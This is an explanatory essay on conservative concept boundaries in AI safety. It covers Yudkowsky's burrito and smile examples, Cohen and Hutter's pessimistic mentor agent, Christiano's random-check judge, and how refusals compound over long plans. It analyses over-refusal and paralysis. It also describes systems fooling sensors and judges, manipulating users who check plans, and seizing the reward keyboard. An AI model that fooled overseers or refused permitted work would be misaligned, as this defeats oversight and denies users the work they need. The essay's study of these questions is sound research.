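# Why conservative concept boundaries lose their use as novelty grows

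## What it means to draw a concept narrowly

A conservative concept boundary limits how far an AI system may stretch a category it has learned from examples. The idea comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep capable AI systems doing what their users intend. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* defines a concept, in the machine-learning sense, as a rule that includes or excludes examples. A system shown some things labeled "burrito" and others labeled "not a burrito" settles on a rule that reproduces those labels, then applies it to unlabeled things. Many rules will reproduce the same labels, and a conservative system picks a fairly simple one that covers the known positive examples and as little else as possible.

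Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI alignment nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posed the problem in this form in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays. He starts with a guessing game in which someone has a category of numbers in mind and answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. Yudkowsky offers four rules that fit all seven answers but classify other numbers, such as 7, 9 and 21, differently.

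| Rule | Numbers covered | 7 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinitely many | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | yes | yes | no |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | yes | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | no | no | no |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest rule and by far the widest. It includes −1 and 9^999, which have little in common with 3 and 19 except being odd. Adding a range lengthens the rule by a few words and excludes almost all of these numbers. Then replacing "odd" with "prime" makes the rule slightly more complex, at least for a learner that already has the concept of a prime, and excludes only 9 and 15. Yudkowsky considers the bare list conservative but not simple, because it only records the answers.

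In machine learning, the *version space* is the set of all candidate concepts that fit every labelled example so far. The four rules are a tiny sample of it here. All its members fit the seven answers equally well, so the learner has to choose among them using a preference of its own, usually for simplicity.

### The harm that narrowness guards against

A preference for simple rules works fairly well for a system that only sorts things, but it can cause trouble when the system searches for things that satisfy the rule, or builds them. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation of why this happens. If a system optimizes over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and one of those variables may be something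 people care about. A simple learned concept is this kind of objective because it depends on only a few properties of the examples and leaves the rest free.

The standard example dates from 2001, when Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they learned as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces, because the same amount of matter can make far more of these than smiling people. Hibbard accused him in *Reply to AIRisk* of preferring drama to truth, and argued that a superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than any human does and would certainly not mistake a molecular picture for a smile.

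Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that a machine could easily tell smiles from molecular smiley faces and still have no label that settles whether the molecular ones belong in the category. Suppose a training set has three smiles as positive examples and assorted frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. A rule that groups molecular smiley faces with the smiles fits these labels perfectly, and so does a rule that excludes them. This seems right about labels, but it leaves open how much other evidence about human wishes a capable machine could use.

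A conservative learner would not need the missing label. Every positive example was a smile on a human head, so the narrow rule would also require a human head and a person experiencing pleasure. Yudkowsky says that a machine with this concept and a preference for familiar methods might still breed humans by ordinary pregnancy and give them heroin. He claims only that this outcome is closer to what the designers wanted than molecular smiley faces are.

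In his other example, a user wants an AI system to make a burrito that is safe to eat, and shows it five good burritos and five other things. If none of the other things contains botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude it. The user could add a burrito laced with botulinum as a negative example, but the system might then allow ricin, and after a ricin example it might allow radioactive iodine-131. The user has to think of each poison before ruling it out this way. A conservative rule relies on the positive examples instead. The five good burritos happen to contain no poison of any kind, so a rule that stays close to them should exclude poisons that the user never thought of.

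Commenters on Arbital asked whether drawing a concept narrowly was any different from tuning a classifier to avoid false positives, and one suggested a training loss that weights a false positive a hundred times as heavily as a false negative. This misses part of the idea, because a training loss counts only errors on labelled examples. If the training set has no poisoned burrito, multiplying the penalty for accepting one by a hundred changes nothing. The reply in the thread was that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the user does not know about, so the system has to stay close to the positives whether or not a negative example is there to rule out a broader concept.

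*Open-Category Classification* sketches a loss that would do this more directly. Besides the usual penalties for errors and complexity, it penalizes the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to any known category. The penalty applies even to regions that contain no examples, so each extension of a category has to capture enough examples to offset it. This share is hard to measure for images because the number of possible images is astronomically large. The post suggests ways to approximate it but reports no experimental results.

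### Too narrow to make anything

A concept that is narrowed far enough stops being useful. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined system that has detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and is told to make a screwdriver. The user wants a fairly average one. If the system uses the simplest concept of a screwdriver, it may make extremely tiny ones, because they are cheap and easy to produce. If it uses a perfectly minimal concept, it may report that it cannot make any new screwdriver, because only the 10,000 it has scanned count as screwdrivers and it cannot copy any of those to the precision of the scan.

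Asking the system to imitate the examples as closely as it can does not remove the difficulty. Taylor and colleagues consider training one network to make objects and another to tell them from the real examples. They point out that a system may be much better at noticing differences than at building objects. If the workshop lacks the exact shades of paint on the original handles, the second network can reject every screwdriver for its colour.

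They also suggest defining the conservative concept as the set of cases that are unambiguously positive. One way to read "unambiguously" is that every rule still under consideration classifies the case as positive. In the number game, the result then depends heavily on which rules those are. With all four of Yudkowsky's rules, the learner cannot classify any new number as positive, because the bare list excludes them all. If the designer drops the bare list as too complicated, 7, 11 and 17 become unambiguous positives. If the designer also drops the primes, 9 and 15 do too. The size of the concept therefore depends on how much complexity the designer tolerates, which the examples do not settle.

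Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet clear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts are "a natural kind", a group whose members share a real common nature. For now, they describe conservative concepts as neither as small nor as simple as possible, and as matching people's intuitions about conservatism, but this description gives no test for identifying them.

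An earlier post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, tries to quantify how unnatural an AI system's burritos are. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the ordinary way of making burritos yields the burrito *x*, and *f*(*x*) the probability that the AI system makes it. The post defines the system's "bits of unnaturalness" as the base-2 logarithm of the largest value of *f*(*x*)/*b*(*x*) over all burritos. If that figure is *n*, then *f*(*x*) is never more than 2^*n* times *b*(*x*). Multiplying both sides by any non-negative measure of harm and summing over all burritos shows that the expected harm from the system's burritos is at most 2^*n* times the expected harm from ordinary ones. At one bit, the expected harm can at most double, and at twenty bits it can grow about a millionfold. The bound's main attraction is that it holds even for harms that nobody has listed. But it treats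 every departure from the ordinary alike, and the post acknowledges that it has no way of deciding which departures are safe.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned whether the problem deserved separate work. Christiano (2016) considered it hopeless to expect a system to extend "burrito" to new cases as people intended. He thought a designer could instead define a burrito as whatever some actual judging process would accept, given enough time, and hope only that the system avoids mistakes. He argued that a learner rewarded by the judge would then have a strong incentive to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" by itself, if the concept is as easy to learn as Yudkowsky supposes. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the system could not seize or fool, for instance with a poison unknown to the judge's builders. Christiano granted that building a good enough judge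 was the biggest open problem for his approach. Their disagreement was therefore more about how strong a judge people could build than about the merits of caution.

### Familiar means and hidden causes

A conservative concept restricts what counts as a result, while *conservative planning* restricts how the system reaches it. The system prefers plans whose steps resemble those that people have already used or approved. A conservative planner buys ingredients and cooks them, even if it could assemble the burrito with nanomachines. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI system in a video game watches human players run about and then has to move a box across a room. It can fly, but a conservative plan keeps it on the ground because the players stayed there.

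A plan can meet one of the two restrictions without meeting the other. A nanofactory might make a completely ordinary burrito, and a cook using only familiar kitchen steps might make a dish that no one would call a burrito. Yudkowsky wants conservative planning partly as a backup for other safeguards. Suppose a rule against large side effects has a loophole, and a system told to paint cars pink arrives at a plan to turn all the matter within reach into pink cars. The plan will probably include a step such as taking stars apart. Nothing in past practice resembles that step, so the system would not take it automatically and could flag it for a user to check. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, a later paper by Marcus Hutter and a co-author, introduces a design that applies a similar idea to whole agents, defining conservative ones as "reluctant to make unprecedented things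 happen".

Yudkowsky warns that, under either restriction, a powerful search for the best case inside a narrow boundary may still find a dangerous one. He adds that the more a design relies on conservatism, the more harm a single loophole can do.

A narrow boundary can be drawn around sensor readings or around the things that cause them. Two burritos can look the same to a camera even though only one is poisonous. Taylor and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system learns the goal of putting food in a room from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food is present. The system could satisfy all three by putting a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, placing a rock of the right weight on the scale and tricking the person into pressing the button. A narrow boundary around the sensor readings would count this fake as a typical example of the concept.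 Yudkowsky therefore wants the boundary drawn around the causes of the readings, the actual sandwich or burrito, as the system's world model represents them.

That choice ties the concept to the world model, and world models change. A system's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and properties it uses to state its world model. An *ontology shift* is a change of world model that removes, splits or replaces the terms used to define a concept. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, gives the ether as an example in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Physicists once described light as a wave in this medium, but later physics has no such medium. An instruction to leave the ether undisturbed would no longer apply to anything.

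### The terms of the dispute

*Refusal*, or abstention, means declining to classify a case or to act on it. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* illustrates this with a human assistant who, when surprised or torn, does only what he considers clearly good in all respects or, better still, stops and asks. The *supervisor* is the person or trusted process that receives such questions. Refusal is meant to avoid *mis-extension*, the error of applying a concept to a new case to which its users would not have applied it.

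*Coverage* is the share of cases that a system answers. Suppose a learner keeps the first three rules in the table and answers only when they agree. On the numbers from 1 to 30 it answers 22 times, a coverage of 73 per cent. From 31 to 60 it answers only for the even numbers, always with no, so coverage falls to half. The learner hasn't changed, but the second range is further from its examples. *Novelty* is how far a case differs from the examples a concept was learned from, under a stated way of describing cases. The description matters because 21 is close to 19 on the number line but less close for a learner that attends to primes.

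Critics hold that a conservative system will refuse nearly everything, and so become useless, once its world model has changed greatly or most of the cases it meets are new. Some defenders answer that a supervisor can widen the boundary step by step as new cases arrive. Others accept the loss of usefulness because they consider a system that does too little less dangerous than one that extends a concept wrongly. A third group rejects the boundary as a long-term solution. *Beyond the human training distribution* argues that an advanced AI cannot make decisions at all without going beyond the cases that humans have judged, and so must learn to extend moral values much as humans do.

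## The argument that refusal becomes paralysis

The critics' case against conservative concepts fits in four lines:

1. A conservative system acts only on cases that closely resemble its examples.
2. As the world changes, or the system's model of it changes, the share of such cases falls towards zero.
3. A refusal produces little or nothing of value.
4. So the system's usefulness falls towards zero.

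Let *c* be the system's coverage, *v* the average value of the cases it handles, and *r* the average value of a refusal. Its usefulness per case is then *cv* + (1 − *c*)*r*. As *c* falls towards zero, usefulness approaches *r*, so the system becomes useless if refusals have no value. This conclusion requires that coverage keep falling and that *v* not rise fast enough to make up the loss. In the number game, coverage dropped from 73 per cent to half, and a system that levelled off there could still be worth having. A system that becomes much better at familiar tasks could also be worth more overall while handling a smaller share of cases.

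People who want to widen the boundary under supervision deny that coverage has to fall, since every case a supervisor approves becomes another example. They also deny that a refusal is worthless, because the answer to one question can settle later cases. The design in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, which passes unfamiliar decisions to a mentor, relies on this. People who think lost value is the smaller risk can accept all four lines of the argument, and so can people who want AI systems to extend concepts by judgment.

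The claim that refusal is worth nothing is clearest in a mathematical model from *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley. In the model, a trained agent chooses at each step between using what it learned and abstaining. Abstaining always earns zero, and the agent never finds out what it would have earned by acting. If it always abstains, it learns nothing about which unfamiliar cases were safe. Plaut favours caution and uses the model to study how an agent can explore carefully. But when the agent can't ask for help, the model has the *r* of zero that the critics' argument depends on.

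### Where unfamiliar cases come from

Some unfamiliar cases arise because the world changes by itself. Plaut points out that an agent may eventually meet a situation that was not possible when its developers trained it. He imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface holding only mugs and ingredients, and then finds a vase there. The training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. A change of place can also create unfamiliar cases. Plaut cites a study of neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

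This is good evidence that unfamiliar cases will keep turning up however thorough the training was. It is weaker evidence that familiar cases will disappear, since on most mornings nothing unfamiliar, such as the vase, turns up.

A change in the system's understanding can do more damage, because it can alter many cases at once without any change in the world. Armstrong's example on AXRP is inertial mass, a concept that made sense only in a Newtonian universe. It stopped working when physicists found that the speed of light is the same however the observer moves. The discovery applied to every object with mass, though none of them had changed. Armstrong places such shifts at one end of a continuum. At the other end is a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car.

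Strictly speaking, though, every case is new. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, observed that the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, is longer almost every day than it has ever been. A system that counted this as a difference from its examples would refuse everything from its first day of use. Armstrong agreed that such differences arise constantly, but would ignore one that gives no sign of mattering to anyone. A conservative system needs some filter of this kind, and the filter's quality partly determines how fast the system's coverage falls.

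The system can also create unfamiliar cases by acting. Armstrong describes an AI system that earned rewards for images in which smiling faces carried the word "happy" and unsmiling faces the word "sad". Once it learned to change the text, it could produce unsmiling faces labelled "happy", a combination absent from its training images. A conservative planner would create fewer such cases, because editing the text is itself unfamiliar, but its caution would not stop people and other AI systems from creating them.

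### Why plans suffer more than single judgments

A plan has more chances to be unfamiliar than a single judgment does, because any of its steps can be unfamiliar. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* explains why a system has to look at the steps. A whole plan is always new in some respect, since nobody has ever put on this particular sock in this particular place with this particular song stuck in their head. A system that required the whole plan to be familiar could therefore never act. It has to judge the plan by its parts, such as the movement of the hands and the stretch of the sock, and combine the results. The post describes a range of ways to combine them. The most aggressive gives the plan the score of its best part, and the most conservative gives it the score of its worst, so one low-scoring part is enough to rule the plan out.

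Suppose each step of a plan has a probability *q* of being unfamiliar, independently of the others, and the system stops at the first unfamiliar step. The system then gets through all *H* steps without stopping with probability (1 − *q*)^*H*.

| Chance that a step is unfamiliar | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
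| 5% | 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |

A system that finds 1 per cent of steps unfamiliar will seem almost unrestricted when tested on single judgments. But it finishes only a little over a third of its hundred-step plans. To finish 90 per cent of thousand-step plans, it would have to find no more than about one step in 9,500 unfamiliar.

The table gives the chances of finishing without a stop. If a supervisor answers promptly and the plan can resume, the same system asks on average one question every hundred steps, which seems much less like paralysis. The argument is therefore strongest for a system that has nobody to ask or must abandon its plan whenever it stops.

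Toby Ord applied the same formula to the errors of AI agents in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. The chance of success would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, so doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. The formula fitted the research organisation METR's results from 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number.

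By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind, as he explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve and found that every model's failure rate declined as tasks got longer. Agents do better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts, and worse on short ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that such a curve cannot show how the failure rate changes within a single task. Even if every task has a constant failure rate, the pooled results can show the same decline when some tasks are harder than others, because most successes on long tasks come from the easier ones.

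Refusals could follow the same pattern, with some plans full of unfamiliar steps and others nearly free of them. The average share of unfamiliar steps is then a poor guide to how many plans finish. In hundred-step plans where 1 per cent of all steps are unfamiliar, 37 per cent of plans finish if the unfamiliar steps fall independently. If they all fall in one plan out of every hundred, 99 per cent finish. If every plan contains exactly one, none do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that dependence between errors can push the result well above or below the figure for independent errors.

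A milder kind of clustering is probably more realistic. Suppose each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of being unfamiliar in half of the plans and a 1.9 per cent chance in the other half. The average is still 1 per cent, but now 53 per cent of hundred-step plans finish, as do 18 per cent of thousand-step plans, compared with almost none of the latter under independence. The completion rate still falls as plans lengthen, but more slowly. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) reaches a similar result for failures that cluster by session. It finds that success can exceed the rate under independence but still tends to zero as chains lengthen, unless some share of sessions cannot fail.

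*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on chains of up to twenty linked subtasks that involve simulated web services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 per cent of subtasks on their own. If successes were independent, it would pass about 35 per cent of twenty-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the grading skips some intermediate checks in a chain. The rest plausibly arises because a model that handles the early parts of a chain tends to handle the later ones. The failures were errors rather than refusals. On the twenty-subtask chains, leaving aside two families of suspect tasks, agents asked for clarification or reported a block in only seven of 219 failed runs. The result therefore gives no refusal rate for a conservative system, but it is a reason to distrust any forecast of paralysis that multiplies the probabilities for each step as if the steps were independent.

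### The tasks for which people most want advanced AI

Clustering helps plans that were mostly familiar anyway, but not tasks that aim to produce something new. A plan to develop a new medicine must contain at least one unfamiliar element, since the medicine does not exist yet. As in the extreme case where every plan contains one unfamiliar step, no such plan finishes without a stop. The conservative planner in Yudkowsky's smile example on Arbital would not invent new drugs. This is reassuring when the goal is to produce smiles, but it would be a serious defect in a planner meant to treat a disease for which no drug exists.

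Value and familiarity are mismatched because people collect examples of things they already know how to do. Where examples are plentiful, someone can usually do the job already, and an AI system mainly makes it faster or cheaper. The system could add most where people have tried and failed, but there they have no successful examples to show it. A system with 90 per cent coverage may therefore be refusing exactly the cases its owners bought it to handle.

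A new result doesn't always need new methods. Chemists searching for a medicine make a compound, test it on cells and start again, perhaps thousands of times. A conservative planner could carry out such a search, because each step resembles one that chemists have approved before. A conservative concept of "medicine" might still exclude whatever the search found, so someone would have to decide whether to accept it, but by then the system would have done most of the work. Relying on familiar steps helps less when a technology needs new methods too, such as a kind of manufacturing that nobody has tried.

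### Doing nothing, doing little and stopping halfway

"Paralysis" covers three outcomes with quite different consequences. Strictly, a paralysed system takes no action. A useless system acts only on trivial matters, so it will make an ordinary burrito but decline everything else. A system can also do harm by stopping halfway through a task.

A paralysed system is easy to notice. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* warns that designers must set a threshold for caution. If it is too low, the system can do nothing, and if it is too high, the system misses important warnings. Owners who see their system doing nothing will probably raise the threshold, losing some protection each time. A useless system is harder to spot because its record consists of successes. Even its coverage can look high if most of the cases it meets are trivial.

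Stopping halfway is the most serious of these outcomes for the critics' argument, because it makes *r* negative. A surgical robot that refuses before the first incision leaves the patient no worse off, but one that stops afterwards leaves the patient with an open incision. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of causing a stop, 63 per cent of hundred-step plans will be stopped, nearly all of them after the system has begun. The system could replace some of these dangerous stops with harmless refusals by checking the whole plan before it starts. But this works only for unfamiliar steps that it can foresee, and operations often require steps that nobody foresaw.

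It may be better to choose a default other than inaction. A commenter on *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* suggested that a system with no acceptable option could keep its options open while it gathers information and talks to the people concerned. The post's author had assumed that nobody yet trusts the system to do this, but agreed that freezing forever would eventually be a bad strategy. Plaut likewise defines abstention as following a fallback policy that is known to be safe, and doing nothing is only one example. The surgical robot's fallback might be to stabilise the patient and close the wound. But the fallback has to work in the situation that caused the stop. A robot that stopped because it did not recognise what it saw inside the patient may not know how to close the wound safely either.

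### Tools that stay in familiar surroundings

Many useful systems are narrow tools that do familiar work in familiar surroundings, so the prediction that familiar cases will run out may never come true for them. In the forum thread *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, a commenter imagined a humanoid factory robot that drops a part and, while trying to retrieve it, opens an emergency exit onto daylight, open sky and buildings. The robot's software tries to compress its sensor readings into the patterns it learned from factory scenes. When too much of the data doesn't fit those patterns, a simpler controller takes over and brings the robot to a controlled stop.

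For a factory, this is a strong answer to the critics. The owner chose the surroundings and has every reason to keep them regular. A stop disrupts little, since someone can walk over and close the door, and a robot that stops once a month is still worth having. It would be odd to call it a failure because it couldn't cope on another planet. But the answer leaves out the tasks where refusal does the most harm, since a tool confined to familiar work won't develop new technology. The critics' argument then applies only to systems with broad or novel work, which are the ones they mainly had in mind.

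Even a factory changes, and another participant in the thread imagined one getting a new machine with AI features of its own. The robot never learned to work beside another AI system, so its training may be a poor guide. But the machine might look ordinary enough that the readings compress well, and the robot would then carry on when it should stop. Working in a narrow environment reduces the number of unfamiliar cases but doesn't make the remaining ones easier to recognise.

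People sometimes keep the world familiar to protect a concept, as they do for a machine. Armstrong observes that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other beings is fairly clear. They would have been harder to extend if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. He mentions the option of avoiding the creation of borderline cases that would undermine the principle. Society would then be following the factory owner's policy, which would require more sacrifice the more people wanted to change.

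The commenter who proposed the controlled stop also suggested a second check. The robot would predict its next sensor readings, add up its errors over time, and shut down if the total became unusually large. Engineers could then add the surprising cases to its training. The commenter thought humans should authorise these updates, because otherwise the robot might leave the factory in stages, freezing at each surprise, training on it automatically and moving on. With human approval, this is a version of the gradual widening that defenders propose for general systems. A narrow tool needs it too if its owner wants to keep using it as the factory changes.

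## The reply that limits can be widened gradually under supervision

People who defend gradual widening expect a conservative system to meet many unfamiliar cases, but not to keep refusing them. They treat each refusal as a request for information, and each answer enlarges the familiar region.

Suppose a system has learned from five burritos, all with wheat tortillas, and today the shop has only corn ones. The narrow rule it learned does not cover a corn burrito, so it refuses to make one, points out the difference and asks the user. The user says corn is fine. The system then looks for a fairly simple rule that covers all six positive examples and little else. "Wheat or corn tortilla" is enough, so it does not widen the rule to "any edible wrapper". After that it uses corn tortillas without asking, but it would ask again before using a lettuce leaf.

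An answer can settle more cases than the one the system asked about. In the number game, a learner that keeps all four of Yudkowsky's rules and answers only when they agree can classify 19 of the numbers from 1 to 30. A single question changes that count as follows.

| Question | Answer | Rules left | Numbers classified, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 4 | 19 |
| Is 7 in the category? | yes | 3 | 22 |
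| Is 7 in the category? | no | 1 | 30 |
| Is 9 in the category? | yes | 2 | 24 |
| Is 9 in the category? | no | 2 | 27 |

Coverage rises whatever the answer. A "no" raises it more here because it removes the broadest rules.

The learner still must ask questions the user can answer. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* gives the example of a classifier that should recognise tanks in photographs but has learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. If it asks about images between these two groups, it may show the user random pixels of medium brightness. The user has no idea whether to call them tanks, and the answer teaches the system nothing about tanks.

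### Flagging unusual steps for a user to check

Plans can go through the same cycle. On Arbital, Yudkowsky distinguishes a planner that looks for a plan with few or no unusual steps from one that looks for the best plan and reports its unusual steps. If every ordinary way of making a burrito had large side effects and only a nanomachine avoided them, the second planner would flag the nanomachine step and wait for the user to check it. The user wouldn't have to read the whole plan.

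Yudkowsky warns that this proposal "would have the standard problems with user checking". Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists two of them: the system has to decide which questions matter most, and it must not manipulate the user. Manipulation can happen without any intention to deceive, because a system that searches for plans that will pass the check will tend to find plans whose dangers the user can't see. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues similarly that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation removes the mistakes that human reviewers would catch. The remaining mistakes are ones the reviewers would miss, and they may not look like mistakes a human would make. The same reasoning applies to flagged steps whenever the system gains from approval.

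Yudkowsky also considers a check that doesn't depend on the user. The system would treat a case as exceptional if it were the only one inside the boundary with some special property that the search selected for. This might catch a bizarre burrito that technically satisfies a narrow rule. But every planned event is special in at least one way, since the system planned it, so a careless version of the check could flag everything.

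### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter gave the reply a mathematical form in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, which appeared in 2020. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 and has a mentor, either a person or a policy that people already trust. It chooses each action in four steps:

1. It keeps a large set of world models, each a complete guess about how actions lead to observations and rewards. It weights them by Bayes' rule, so models that have predicted well gain weight.
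2. It takes the models with the most weight, one by one, until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that its designers choose.
3. For each possible policy, it calculates the expected reward in every one of these models and keeps the lowest figure, the policy's worst-case value. It picks the policy with the highest worst-case value.
4. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn there. If this beats the worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor acts instead.

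A higher β brings in less likely models, which makes the agent more pessimistic. Suppose the agent has only three world models and has to choose between its usual burrito recipe and one with a new preservative.

| World model | Weight | Value of usual recipe | Value of new recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preservative is harmless | 90% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The preservative is poisonous | 8% | 0.7 | 0 |
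| The whole kitchen is contaminated | 2% | 0 | 0 |

With β at 0.85, the agent considers only the harmless model and uses the preservative. With β at 0.95, it also considers the poisonous one and keeps to the usual recipe. With β at 0.99, it considers all three, finds that every plan has a worst-case value of zero, and hands over to the mentor. If the mentor then cooks in that kitchen and everyone stays well, the contamination model loses weight. Once that model has less than 1 per cent of the weight, the agent can cook the usual recipe by itself.

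Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor would, and the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. The proof assumes that the agent's world models include the true world, that its mentor models include the mentor's real policy, and that actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount. The result holds for every β below 1, so under these assumptions the agent can't stay paralysed forever unless its mentor does too.

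But the result sets no limit on how long the agent takes to become useful. Cohen and Hutter point out that no such bound on lost reward is possible in environments this general, because these may contain traps from which no agent can recover. The agent's performance is also measured against the mentor's, so matching the mentor is worth little if the world has changed so much that the mentor no longer knows what to do.

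Their other guarantee concerns precedent. Take any event that has never happened. The probability that the agent will ever be the one to cause it for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / *w*,

where *w* is the weight that the agent initially gives to one particular world model. This model matches the real world exactly until the event happens, and after that it predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can count against this model without counting equally against the true one. As long as the agent considers it, every plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another plan or hands over to the mentor.

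This requires the agent's set of world models to contain the true one and every other model up to some limit of computational complexity, and the event must be computable within that limit. Nobody has to describe the event or even recognise it when it happens, which makes the guarantee much stronger than a list of forbidden outcomes. But the guarantee doesn't cover events that the mentor causes, and it no longer applies to an event once the mentor has caused it. Cohen adds, in the forum post introducing *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, that taking an action which *eventually* leads to a disaster is a different event from the disaster itself. The event of taking such an action may be harder to compute, in which case the guarantee may not cover it.

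The supervisor also has a different role in this design than in Yudkowsky's flagged steps. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if people could trust the mentor never to carry it out by accident. Their mentor acts in the agent's place instead of approving the agent's action, so the mentor doesn't have to spot the danger in a clever plan. This protects against plans that merely look safe, but the agent can't learn from the mentor how to do things that the mentor can't do.

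### How useful the pessimistic agent would be

Cohen had doubts about this himself. In his post on *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, he wrote that "it is not clear to me how useful the agent would be" with β high enough for people to be confident of its safety. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting and is less likely to outperform a human. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who summarised the work for the Alignment Newsletter, thought it valuable but wrote that with β that high, the agent might always defer to the mentor and so be of no use. The agent also needs far too much computation to run, and Cohen thought practical approximations might lose the safety results.

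The theorem that deferral dies out for any β below 1 sets no limit on how long this takes. An agent that becomes independent after ten thousand years is useless to the people who built it, so Shah's worry still matters in practice, even though it contradicts the theorem if taken literally.

The doubt is more serious because safety requires a β very close to 1. If *w* is one in a million, keeping the risk of a particular event below 1 per cent requires a β of about 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act for a long time first would help, because the true model would gain weight, which would raise *w*. Even so, Cohen warns that more complicated events need a higher β.

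Cohen and Hutter's argument that the agent is useful assumes much less pessimism. They ask how often people fail to exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, given their observations, and tentatively answer "very often". An agent with β at 0.99 could exploit such patterns and outperform its mentor. They prove that the agent outperforms its mentor in one toy case, where choosing heads earns a reward of 1 and choosing tails earns ½. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose, while the agent ends up choosing heads more than half of the time, whatever its β. In more complex environments, the useful agent and the provably safe one may have very different values of β.

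Cohen suggests the gap may matter less for some dangers. An agent might suspect that its reward depends only on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard, which would give it a reason to seize the keyboard. If it also considers a model in which reward depends on whether its operators are satisfied, seizing the keyboard has a low worst-case value. He expects this to work at a much lower β than the theorem needs to rule out human extinction.

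His later post *Safety cases for Pessimism* adds another way to keep the agent useful, which is to make it pessimistic only about chosen questions. An agent could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, while staying neutral about whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would probably prevent many pointless refusals. But somebody has to choose the questions, and they would leave out any danger that nobody had thought of.

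### A judge instead of a boundary

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that a system that is going to consult a judge anyway may not need a special notion of conservatism. He thought the key question was how powerful the judge had to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but thought it more likely that the judge needed to be only modestly more powerful than the system making the burritos.

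Part of his reason was that the judge could examine each burrito with a probability of about 1 per cent. Even if an examination used 50 times the resources needed to make a burrito, checking would add only about 50 per cent, on average, to the resources used in production.

Random checks of this kind work better as an incentive than as a filter. A system that can't tell which burritos the judge will examine does best by making all of them acceptable. But if it poisons one burrito in a hundred by mistake, and the judge examines one in a hundred, it will make about 10,000 burritos, on average, before the judge catches a poisoned one. By then people will have eaten about 99 other poisoned ones. A conservative system sends the judge the unfamiliar burritos, where mistakes are more likely, before anyone eats them. Christiano's scheme can therefore replace the boundary where early mistakes do little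 harm, as in training, but is a poor substitute where one mistake could be disastrous.

Extra resources may not be enough for the judge either. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that an overseer can find it difficult to reward an agent correctly, even when the overseer is smarter, because the agent may know things about its own action that the overseer does not. A cook who knows that the lettuce came from a contaminated field can fool a much cleverer judge who sees only the burrito. Christiano accepted that just asking the judge to evaluate the burrito would not work, but he expected researchers to find a strategy that would let her win.

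The two men argued about occasional checks at greater length in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. Christiano imagined taking a system that behaves safely when it consults humans and having it consult them only with a small probability. The rest of the time, it would predict what they would say and act on that prediction. He argued that this version could fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if the original system would have failed too.

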